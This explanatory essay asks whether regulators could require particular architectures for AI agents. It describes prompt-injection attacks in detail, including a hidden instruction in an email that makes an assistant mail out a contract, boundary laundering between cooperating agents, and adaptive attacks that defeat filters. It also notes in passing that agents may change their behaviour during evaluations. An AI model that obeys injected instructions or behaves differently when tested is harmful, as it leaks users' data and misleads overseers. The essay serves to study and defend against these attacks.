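# Could Regulators Require Particular Architectures for AI Agents?

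## What an agent architecture is, and what mandating one would mean

An architecture mandate for AI agents would be a legal requirement to build them in a particular way, for example by keeping the part that reads text from strangers apart from the part that can act. An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans steps and carries them out by calling software tools. Businesses use agents to answer customers, process invoices, screen job applicants and write code. The idea of regulating how agents are built has a precedent in ordinary software. Governments have urged software makers to adopt memory-safe programming languages because these prevent a whole class of flaws, such as reading or writing outside allotted memory. A choice of architecture might similarly remove flaws that let strangers hijack an agent through the text it reads.

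### The parts of an agent

The US standards agency, NIST (2026), describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The model only produces output, usually text. Some of that text is a tool call, a request that other software do something, such as send an email or run code. The scaffolding recognises the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step. Permissions set what each tool can reach. Memory carries information from one step or task to the next. At an approval step, the software waits for a person to agree. An agent's architecture is how the system is divided into models, tools, permissions, memory and approval steps, and how these parts are connected. It does not include the model's training.

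Suppose a manager at a manufacturing company uses an email assistant whose model comes from an outside supplier. Its three tools read the inbox, open files in a folder of contracts, and send mail from the manager's address. Its permissions cover every message and contract and let it write to any recipient. Its memory holds the current conversation and some notes from earlier tasks. The developer has not included an approval step, so the assistant sends mail without asking the manager first.

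A stranger now sends the manager what looks like a delivery notice. Small white type below the visible text contains an instruction to find the contract with the company's largest customer and mail it to an outside address. The manager asks for a summary of the morning's mail. When the assistant opens the notice, the hidden line enters the model's input along with the manager's request, and the model treats both as instructions. It calls the tool that opens the contract, then the tool that sends mail, and the contract leaves the company before the manager reads the summary.

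This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in untrusted content as if its user had given them. Untrusted content is text or data that someone other than the agent's user or operator could have written, including most of an inbox. The attacker needed no stolen password, and every tool call fell within the assistant's permissions. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* documents a real flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since fixed, that let a single crafted email extract private data without the victim clicking anything. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) traces such leaks to the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a channel for sending data out. The manager's assistant has all three, each because of a decision about its architecture.

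Security engineers have long used least privilege to prevent excessive access, giving a component only the permissions its task needs. Under this principle, an assistant whose owner never asks about contracts would not have access to the contracts folder. The Australian Signals Directorate co-wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Careful adoption* calls strict adherence to least privilege critical, and cites an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of overly broad permissions.

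Limiting an agent to the permissions it needs helps less when the task needs all of them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an email assistant to reply to a message with whatever information the sender wants. The assistant has to read a stranger's text, look things up and send mail, so no permission is superfluous. Privilege separation addresses this combination by splitting the system so that the part exposed to untrusted content cannot itself take consequential actions. A developer can add constrained tool access, in which software outside the model limits which tools the agent can call and with what arguments. For instance, the sending tool might accept only addresses from the user's contact list.

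### Why architecture is separable from training

Developers can also try to train the model to ignore hidden instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say this offers some protection but no guarantee. They compare the problem to adversarial examples in computer vision, doctored inputs that still fooled image classifiers after more than a decade of research. Developers can have the user confirm each action, but tired or overloaded people approve things they should not. The researchers put more hope in controls around the model, which might keep the system secure even if the model remains vulnerable. For example, a contact-list check on the sending tool works the same way however persuasive the hidden instruction is.

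*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) draws a similar boundary, with controls that constrain what an agent may do and leave what the model says to those who train it. Such controls fit naturally at the point where a tool call leaves the model. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a study of agents in regulated finance, treats that point as the single place where software can inspect a request, check it against the agent's mandate and log it. It also warns that agent frameworks do not expose this point by default, so somebody has to build it in.

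There is also a legal reason for the separation. The company that trains a model is often not the one that turns it into an email assistant. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that when an agent runs on another firm's general-purpose model, the European Union's AI Act regulates the model and the system separately and gives their providers different duties. A rule about architecture would fall mainly on the system's provider, who chooses the tools and permissions but may have no means of retraining the model.

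The separation has limits. Software around the model can stop the assistant from mailing a contract to a stranger, but it cannot ensure that the summary the manager reads is accurate. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even when untrusted text cannot change which actions an agent takes, it may still alter the body of an email the user asked for.

Nannini and colleagues raise a different doubt, about whether the law should classify agents by architecture. They write that the AI Act "regulates AI systems, not architectural patterns", and that an agent's legal obligations depend on the domain it works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects. They recommend that a provider start by listing the agent's external actions and data flows. But they also argue that any technical standard implementing the Act's cybersecurity article would have to address privilege management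 at the architectural level. These positions are compatible, because a legislator can use what agents do to decide which ones to regulate, and then regulate how developers build them.

### Design, performance and management-based rules

Much of the vocabulary for comparing such rules comes from the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and several co-authors. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by whether the regulator steps in at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's activity.

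A design standard, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based regulation, prescribes how a firm must build something. It applies at the acting stage. For the email assistant, it might read: "The component that reads incoming messages shall have no access to any tool that sends mail or opens stored files."

*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) defines a performance standard as one that specifies the required outcome and leaves the measures to the regulated firm. For the assistant, such a standard could read: "In a test with 1,000 hostile messages that the vendor has not seen, the assistant shall not disclose the contents of any contract to an unauthorised recipient." The vendor could pass by using privilege separation, better training, a filter or a method nobody has thought of yet.

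A management-based rule applies at the planning stage and requires a firm to assess its own risks and plan for them. Such a rule for the assistant might read, "The vendor shall identify the ways in which an incoming message could cause disclosure of files, adopt controls against them, record its tests, and review the plan whenever it changes the model or the tools." US meat processors already follow a rule of this kind. They must identify the points in production where contamination can arise, set a limit for each, and keep records that government inspectors may examine. Management-based rules vary in how much they require. Coglianese and Lazer note that a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to write a reduction plan but not to follow it.

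In a passage that the Mercatus Center quotes, Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead describe design and performance standards as "end points along a spectrum". In their example, a regulator can require that vegetation beside railway track not become a fire hazard, or that it stay at least three feet from the track. Both are performance standards, but the first leaves the railway a good deal of judgment and the second leaves almost none. For agents, the rule "No incoming message may cause the assistant to send a file without the manager's approval" is a similar hybrid, since it states a result and nearly dictates an approval step.

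US policy has long favoured regulating results over methods. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, presidential orders since the early 1990s have directed agencies to specify performance objectives whenever feasible, and the White House budget office justifies this approach on the grounds that it gives firms the flexibility to comply at lower cost. The approach requires that someone be able to measure the result.

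Coglianese and Lazer use this to explain when to choose each of the three. Performance standards suit problems whose results a regulator can measure easily. Design standards suit industries in which firms operate alike and the technology stays stable. Management-based rules have the strongest case where results are hard to measure and firms differ. The email assistant fits none of these neatly. A regulator can count leaks in a laboratory test, but a leak in daily use may look like ordinary mail. Nannini and colleagues observe that most agents share a basic pattern of a language model calling tools. That favours a design standard, but it is uncertain whether the pattern will stay stable.

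In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply the same reasoning to AI in general and favor management-based rules. They argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for regulators to fix designs or even uniform tests in advance, and that rigid rules would deprive society of useful innovation. They point to earlier management-based rules that reduced toxic air pollution and foodborne illness. But where a technical best practice for a specific problem is apparent enough, they accept that a regulator can prescribe it alongside the general duty to manage risk. Their example is a requirement that a chatbot respond to a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis hotline. Much of the argument over architecture mandates is about whether prompt injection is narrow and well understood enough for a prescribed remedy.

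### Degrees of compulsion

Rules also vary in how strongly they bind developers. From weakest to strongest, the usual forms are guidance, a voluntary pledge, a procurement condition, liability and a statutory requirement. Any of the three kinds of rule can take nearly any of these forms, as the design rule for the email assistant shows.

An agency could issue guidance recommending that developers separate reading from sending, and developers could ignore it without penalty. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners already recommend something close to this, with distinct roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator" and clear boundaries between them. Under a voluntary pledge, vendors would publicly promise to build their assistants that way, and a vendor that broke the promise would mainly risk its reputation. A procurement condition would bar government departments from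 buying an assistant without the separation, but vendors could still sell it to everyone else.

Liability applies after harm has occurred. The manager's company could sue over the leaked contract, and a court might treat the missing separation as evidence of carelessness. A statutory requirement would apply to every product in its scope before any harm occurred, with penalties for selling one that did not comply. The order is only approximate, since a vendor whose largest customer is a defence ministry may fear a procurement condition more than a distant lawsuit.

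The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018) uses "regulation" only for binding commands, which include liability rules but not voluntary guidelines. By that definition, most of the campaign for memory-safe languages has not been regulation, because governments have relied chiefly on guidance and voluntary pledges. The phrase "mandate it like memory safety" combines a technical strategy, removing a class of flaws by design, with a legal command, which the campaign has mostly not used. Evidence that the strategy works for agents would not show that requiring it by law works.

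A mandate also matters more for some features than for others. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) recommends that regulators start with features developers have little commercial reason to build. Many developers already display an agent's reasoning, which users like to see, but few report whether the sandbox, the sealed environment in which an agent runs, is still intact.

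### Feasible, checkable and robust

An architecture rule can't do much good unless it is feasible, can be checked, and still works as AI capabilities change.

A rule is feasible if developers can use known methods to build a compliant agent that does its job and sells at a price buyers will pay. For the email assistant, this would mean that several vendors could separate reading from sending in a product that still handles ordinary requests, including replies that draw on stored files. The rule would fail this test if regulators waived it often, because it would protect few people if most products were exempt.

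A rule is checkable if outside inspectors can determine, at reasonable cost, whether the product in use complies, and if different inspectors would reach the same answer. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* would have evaluators confirm both that a required design pattern is present and that it behaves as expected. A vendor's diagram is not enough to confirm either. An inspector of the email assistant would have to see which permissions the reading component holds while it runs, and confirm that customers are running the same version. Performance rules are also difficult to check, because a good test result may not carry over to daily use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

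A rule is robust if it keeps preventing the harm as models improve, without a rewrite for each generation, and leaves room for safer designs that nobody has invented yet. A rule can stop protecting people when a more capable agent finds a route that the drafters overlooked. It can also keep an outdated design in use, because, as Coglianese and Lazer observe, requiring a specific technology can remove a firm's incentive to look for a better one. If the design rule for the email assistant covers only outgoing mail, it will stop protecting the contracts once the assistant can send calendar invitations with attachments. If it covers every channel by which data can leave, it will last longer, but the inspector will have many more channels to find and examine.

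## Architectures that limit what a deceived agent can do

Most designs that a regulator might require are based on the assumption that attackers will sometimes deceive the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the underlying principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. At a minimum, the agent must then have no access to tools that could expose private data or corrupt important records. Its output must also be safe, because a link in a summary, for example, can send private data to an attacker's server when the user clicks it.

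### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six patterns, some much stricter than others.

In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one of a few predefined actions and never receives the result. A shop's chatbot might send a customer a link to their last order or to the page for changing a password. Hostile text in the order records can't hijack the model, because the model never reads those records. But developers have to foresee every useful action, and the agent loses much of the flexibility that makes a language model worth using.

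In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it sees any of their results. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third step, though it can change what the email says. A short plan may still be dangerous if the tools are powerful. An assistant that tidies files might commit to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Hidden text could then make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

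The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model that can return only a tightly limited answer. For example, when a system collects a month's invoices for the accounts department, a separate model checks each file and answers yes or no to whether it is an invoice. Another part of the system gathers the matches and sends them. A malicious file can at most get itself included, which its author could also have achieved by forging an invoice.

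The Dual LLM pattern is a more general version of this. One model plans and calls tools, and another reads untrusted text but has no tools. In the code-then-execute pattern, the planning model goes further and writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives.

Context minimisation deals with hostile text in the user's own prompt. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, then deletes the customer's words before the model writes its answer.

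Beurer-Kellner and colleagues distinguish these patterns from precautions they recommend for every agent, such as running code in a sandbox. They examine ten applications, and no pattern suits them all. Three of the six patterns fit an email assistant, but only Dual LLM fits an agent that writes software. A rule that required a single pattern would therefore work for some products but severely limit others.

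### The Dual LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) divided an assistant into two models and a controller. The privileged model takes instructions from the user and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the developer should expect it to "go rogue at any moment". The controller is ordinary software that runs the tools and passes material between the models.

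Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model has the controller fetch the email and store it under a name, such as VAR1. It then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. Finally, the privileged model has the controller show VAR2 to the user. The privileged model refers to both texts by name and never reads them, so a hidden instruction in the email cannot reach it.

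The one exception is when the quarantined model sorts a message into one of a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the privileged model.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and its protection fails if a single programming mistake passes untrusted text to the privileged model. The quarantined model's output can also trick the user directly. It might contain private data encoded as gibberish, with a promise that pasting it into a website will produce a funny picture.

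### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, fixes a flaw that its designers found in Dual LLM. Willison (2025) describes their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document that Bob requested at a meeting. The quarantined model has to find Bob's address and the document's name in the meeting notes. Anyone who can edit the notes can add an instruction to return a different address. The privileged model never reads that instruction and its plan doesn't change, but the document goes to the attacker's address.

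In CaMeL, the privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program for it in a restricted version of Python. The program calls tools, and it calls the quarantined model when it has to read untrusted text. It can require the quarantined model's answer to be of a particular type, such as an email address. A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, that record where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the arguments against a security policy. Bob's address came from the notes, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. It sends the document if the address is on an approved list, and otherwise blocks the call or asks the user.

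Someone has to write and update those policies. CaMeL's designers list this as a limitation, along with the fatigue users feel when they are asked for approval too often. Willison, after two decades in application security, is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

### The email assistant under three designs

If the stranger's delivery notice is in the manager's inbox again, the email assistant's next action depends on its design and on what the manager asks it to do.

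| The manager's request | Undefended | Dual LLM | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarise this morning's mail." | The contract goes to the attacker. | The contract stays, but the summary may be false. | The contract stays, but the summary may be false. |
| "Send our auditor the contract she asks for in this morning's mail." | The contract goes to the attacker. | The contract may go to an address that the attacker supplied. | The interpreter stops the unknown address or asks the manager. The auditor may get the wrong contract. |
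| "Deal with anything urgent in my inbox." | The assistant does the work and obeys the hidden instructions too. | The assistant can't act on what the messages say. | The assistant handles only the cases its program foresaw. |

The first request shows the main benefit of separation. In both protected designs, the only model that reads the notice has no tools. But it can still write a false summary, perhaps one reporting a change in a supplier's bank details, and the manager may act on that summary.

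With the second request, the quarantined model has to pick the auditor's address out of the morning's mail, and the notice may contain a false one. CaMeL catches this because the interpreter records that the address came from the inbox. But if the policy allows the auditor to see every contract, the interpreter does not stop the notice from changing which contract she receives. A hurried manager might also approve the attacker's address.

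People want assistants for tasks like the third request. Under Dual LLM, the privileged model has no access to the messages' contents, so it can't decide how to respond. CaMeL's program can include branches for expected cases, such as adding an event to the calendar when the quarantined model classifies a message as a meeting invitation, but it can't add new responses after the mail is read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this a small loss for email, since an assistant should rarely take new instructions from its owner's correspondents.

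### Which actions may depend on untrusted data

A legal rule would have to say exactly what these designs guarantee. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapt a property from computer security called control-flow integrity. Let *u* stand for the user's request and other trusted information, such as descriptions of the tools, and let *d* stand for untrusted data. The agent first derives a plan from the trusted information alone:

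*P* = *f*(*u*)

It then runs the plan *P* on *d*. *P* specifies which tools the agent will call, and in what order, for every result the tools might return. The agent has control-flow integrity if *d* does not influence *P*. Hostile text then can't add a tool call to the plan.

Untrusted data can still influence the outcome in other ways. It can determine which branch of the plan runs. If the plan pays an invoice marked overdue and files any other, whoever writes the invoice decides which happens. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a violation. Untrusted data can also affect the arguments of a tool call, as with Bob's address, and the text that the user reads. Peters-Gill and colleagues also relay two criticisms of CaMeL by Garby and colleagues, who found that its interpreter can miss some cases in which a value depends on an untrusted condition, and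 that retrying repeatedly after failures can leak information.

A stricter property, noninterference, would require the probabilities of the agent's actions and outputs to stay the same whatever the untrusted data contained, although the data could still affect whether the program finishes. CaMeL does not have this property. Taken literally, it would prohibit summarising an email, because a summary depends on what the email contains. A workable rule therefore has to specify which kinds of dependence on untrusted data are allowed.

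Labels control what goes into the arguments. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the simplest scheme, in which every piece of data is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. The paper traces such labels to computer security research in the 1970s. When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label, so anything that includes untrusted data is itself untrusted.

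Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also use a finer label for secrecy, the set of people who may read something. If *R*(*x*) is the set of permitted readers of *x*, then a text *z* made from *x* and *y* has the readers that both allow:

*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

For example, suppose only the manager and the company's lawyer are allowed to read a contract, and only the manager, the lawyer and the sales team are allowed to read a price list. An email that draws on both may go only to the manager and the lawyer.

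With these labels, a one-line rule can allow the email assistant to send message *m* to recipient *r* only if *r* came from a trusted source and belongs to *R*(*m*). The first condition prevents a stranger from choosing the recipient, and the second prevents contracts from reaching outsiders. Neither condition depends on whether *m* is true, so the assistant can still send false content.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft also define which tasks an agent can complete if its planner never learns anything from tool results. It can complete only data-independent tasks, where the same tool calls and final response would work whatever the data turned out to be. Forwarding the latest sales report to the boss is one example. "Complete the tasks due today in my TODO app" is data-dependent, because the agent has to read the list to know what to do. Their system, FIDES, can complete some data-dependent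 tasks. It hides data from the planner only when reading the data would restrict later tool calls, and it lets a quarantined model answer narrow questions about the hidden data.

### Letting harmless types of data through

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the quarantined model may send the privileged model only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance. Because the quarantined model can't send free text, an attacker can't use it to pass on a written instruction, such as one to delete a file. The design also caps the number of values in a message, so that an attacker can't encode a command as a series of values.

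One of Jacob and colleagues' three test cases is a shopping agent that judges products partly by customer reviews, any of which might contain an injection. The quarantined model reads each review and returns two scores, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. In another case, an agent that fixes software bugs receives details such as the file name, line number and bug type, but not the text of the bug report. They report that no attack succeeded in any of the three cases.

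The design doesn't protect against lies. A fake review can still raise a product's score to ten out of ten, and Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading content from the attacks they aim to stop. Developers must also decide in advance what information the privileged model will need, which is easier for a shopping agent than for one that might receive any request.

### Rules for individual tool calls

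Policy languages are less disruptive because they leave the agent unchanged and check its tool calls before they run. Progent is the best-known example. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), its rules allow or forbid a tool under stated conditions, and can specify what the agent should do when the software blocks a call. The manager's company might use such a rule to let the agent send email only to addresses at the company's own domain.

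Few users will write such rules for every request, so Progent can have a language model draft them. The prompts in *Progent* (2025) instruct the model to write rules for the tools relevant to the user's query. After a tool call, the model considers whether the result requires changing them. These updates make the agent more flexible, but *Extending the Formalism* warns that hostile text in a tool's result may cause an update to relax the rules. It adds that the guarantees depend on the rules being right, that people often get them wrong, and that checks on tool calls don't prevent harmful text in the agent's answers.

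Rules that check only the tool's name miss attacks that change the tool's inputs. In an example from *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a user tells an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and injected text from elsewhere proposes the same payment to another account. The tool and the amount are correct, but the recipient is wrong. ToolFence records that the recipient must come from that bill and rejects a value from anywhere else. The check does not help if the bill itself is forged.

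ToolFence can also allow useful steps that the first set of rules left out. When the agent proposes one, a separate model reviews it and may grant a limited permission. Li and colleagues argue that banning all outside instructions would break ordinary tasks, such as logging in to a website that emails the user a code and says where to enter it.

### When protected agents work together

In many products, one agent now hands parts of a job to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that giving each agent CaMeL's protection does not protect the group. They built a system in which a coordinator could call on one agent to search a database and another to send messages. They told the system to send Julie a summary of some job applicants on Slack, a workplace chat service. They also planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address.

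The database agent and the coordinator both treated the planted text as data. The coordinator then put the summary into a sentence asking the messaging agent to send it to Julie. The messaging agent treated everything from the coordinator as its user's instruction, so its privileged model read the planted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

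Their remedy gives each agent one channel for trusted instructions and another for data, with an interpreter that keeps tool results out of the instruction channel. The leaking system would have complied with a rule that required separation "within each agent", so the drafters would also have to cover the connections between agents.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is short enough to put in a statute. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of three properties:

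- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not operate on its own. It needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers find a way to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably.

The manager's assistant has all three properties. The developer could remove the first by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, or the second by keeping it away from private data. The developer could instead restrict the third by letting it write only to trusted recipients, or by having the manager check each draft. Meta also allows some agents to change which of the properties they have during a session. For example, an agent could browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before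 it opens internal systems.

Meta says it took inspiration for its rule from one for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. It also credits Willison's account of how private data, malicious text and an outgoing channel combine to cause leaks. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells programmers to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language (one that allows memory corruption) and high privilege. Chromium says Chrome's security team generally refuses new code that combines all three. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the rule to 2019.

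Meta's list does derive from the browser rule, but it has no equivalent of the unsafe language, and it divides high privilege into access and the power to act. A browser programmer can keep both the untrusted input and the privilege by switching to a safe language. Agent developers have no such option, because no available model reliably resists injection. Meta in effect treats every model as an unsafe language, so the developer has to give up something useful or involve a person. Spanish authorities have since adopted a version of the rule for agents.

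The rule does not settle whether an assistant built on CaMeL complies. The assistant as a whole has all three properties, although neither of its models has all three, so compliance depends on whether the interpreter counts as a reliable means of validation. A regulator who copied the rule would have to decide that. Meta notes that the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes or misinformation in its answers, and that users may approve actions without checking them.

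### Measured protection and cost

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings. Researchers measure how many tasks an agent completes and how often an attack makes it do what the attacker wanted. CaMeL's designers wrote in 2025 that it "effectively solves" the benchmark. That was true of security, but CaMeL also made agents much less useful. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) found in *Twin Agent* that it halved the number of tasks Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed. They had reduced the number of retries CaMeL allows, which accounts for about four percentage points of the loss.

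Later models lose less performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents carry out together. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The extra channel between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data and then needed a step that the plan lacked.

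They also adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran 949 attacks per model. On average, 12.9% succeeded against unprotected agents, 0.2% against agents with CaMeL, and none once the separate channels were in place. Every attack that got past CaMeL used boundary laundering. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without added protection, but the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from this because participants in a large public competition had found successful attacks on every frontier model tested.

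How well FIDES resists attacks can depend heavily on its policies. It stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies, but Costa and colleagues found that without them, practical attacks worked against every planner they tried, including FIDES. Peters-Gill and colleagues used no policies and still saw almost no successful attacks on CaMeL, which suggests that their attacks mostly tried to add new actions rather than corrupt the values in planned ones. When Costa and colleagues enforced the same policies on FIDES and on a basic agent, FIDES completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1.

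Twin Agent is designed to avoid the drawbacks of planning ahead. An "Explore Agent" reads untrusted text but can't take privileged actions. A "Safe Agent" can act but never sees the text. At each step, the Explore Agent reviews what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters, which a detector screens for injections. The design is based on the observation that attacks on strong models tend to need long texts, while a useful hint can be short. Hu and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo and on 232 debugging tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, with attacks added to the bug reports.

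| Test and model | Design | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| SWE-bench, GPT-5.2 | Dual LLM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SWE-bench, GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

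The Dual LLM agent fixed nothing because this version allowed no communication from the quarantined side, so the agent had no information about the bugs it was supposed to fix. Twin Agent's success rate on AgentDojo's Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, a loss that isn't visible in its averages.

Those attacks were fixed in advance. When Hu and colleagues designed attacks specifically against Twin Agent, 4.7% succeeded on the debugging tasks. They reran the 11 successful attacks five times each and none worked again, but an attacker may need only one success. With hints limited to 50 or 100 characters, Twin Agent costs about twice as much to run on these tasks as an ordinary agent. It also has no formal guarantee, since free text still reaches the agent that can act. CaMeL provides stronger assurance, but for a narrower range of tasks.

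These defenses can also slow an agent down. On a subset of tasks, Li and colleagues found that ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, and CaMeL took 12.95 times as long. With Alibaba's Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, ToolFence cut the rate of successful attacks from 21.2% to zero and reduced usefulness by only two percentage points.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) examines a later stage, after the agent has proposed something dangerous. The design applies an old accounting principle that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. A planner drafts each action, and a policy gate made of ordinary software approves or refuses it. An executor runs only what the gate approved, and an auditor reviews the records. Each approval covers the exact contents of the file that will run and can be used only once.

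In a benchmark of 313 cases, the full system reduced the rate of successful attacks from 98.3% to 7.7%. A conventional sandbox accounts for much of the reduction, since without it the rate was 30.8%. The system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. The overall figures rely partly on a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, the success rate was similar, at 7.6%, but the real and simulated sandboxes often produced different results in individual cases.

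Jing also tried only telling three language models to seek approval before dangerous actions, and 94.7% of attempts to get around the restriction succeeded. The benchmark exposed four defects in the software, including one that let an agent obtain approval for a file and then swap it for another. Design review had caught none of them, which suggests that inspecting agents on paper can miss such defects.

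### Filters and training against adaptive attackers

Filters and model training are easier to add to an existing product, but they do worse against attackers who adapt to them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to revise attacks based on whether earlier versions had worked. A filter called PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the revised attacks succeeded. PIGuard and another filter also reduced agents' usefulness by between a quarter and a half, because they removed harmless text along with the attacks. Adaptive attacks can also defeat training a model to ignore injected instructions, according to work cited by Jacob and colleagues, who conclude that such defences tend to get worse as attackers improve.

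Architectural defences held up better. Revised attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent on GPT-4o-mini, and Progent reduced usefulness by at most seven percentage points. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Ma and colleagues explain that rewording an attack does not help against a system that tracks where data came from, provided that the system's policies are correct.

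They also found that the risk depends on how much of the task the user leaves unspecified. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" specifies everything. "Pay the bill in this file" leaves the amount and recipient to be read from the file, and "do all the tasks on my to-do list" lets outside text determine even which actions the agent takes. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases with requests like the to-do list, and in no more than 63.9% with the other two kinds. Progent and some similar systems kept the rate at or below 11% for all three. But for many of the vaguest requests, they did this by allowing only tools that read data, which would also prevent the agent from doing much of what the user wanted.

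### The objection from general-purpose agents

Critics reply that tight designs protect agents by ruling out the most valuable ones. A general-purpose agent has to read unexpected content and decide how to respond, which strict separation prevents. Hu and colleagues make this point about programming, where an agent repeatedly runs code, sees it fail and changes its approach. Ma and colleagues observe that people typically leave details to their agents rather than spell out every action.

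Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that agents built with their patterns cannot perform arbitrary tasks. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on the current class of language models. They therefore ask which useful agents developers can secure today. Some useful agents, such as an invoice collector or a product recommender, do not need to perform arbitrary tasks.

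Type-directed separation and Twin Agent narrow the gap by letting a little information through. Type-directed separation requires developers to know in advance what the agent will need, and Twin Agent relies on test results instead of a guarantee. Neither design is yet both provably secure and suited to open-ended tasks. Regulators could feasibly require strict separation for many agents with a defined job. Requiring it for every agent would remove some popular products from the market or force their makers to constantly ask users for approval.

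## Memory-safe languages and the secure-by-design pledge

Ordinary programmers face a milder version of the trade-off between safety and flexibility. Operating systems, browsers and much industrial software rely on code written in C and C++, which let programmers decide where the computer stores each piece of data and when it reuses the space. That control makes programs fast, but a small mistake can let an attacker take over the computer. Memory-safe languages prevent most of these mistakes by taking away some of that control.

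### Two memory errors

Suppose an email program written in C sets aside eight bytes of memory for a sender's name. The next byte is a flag, which is 1 if the user trusts the sender and 0 otherwise. The program copies the name from each incoming message into this space without checking the name's length. A stranger sends a message with a nine-byte name whose last byte is 1. The first eight bytes fill the space, the ninth overwrites the flag, and the program treats the stranger as trusted.

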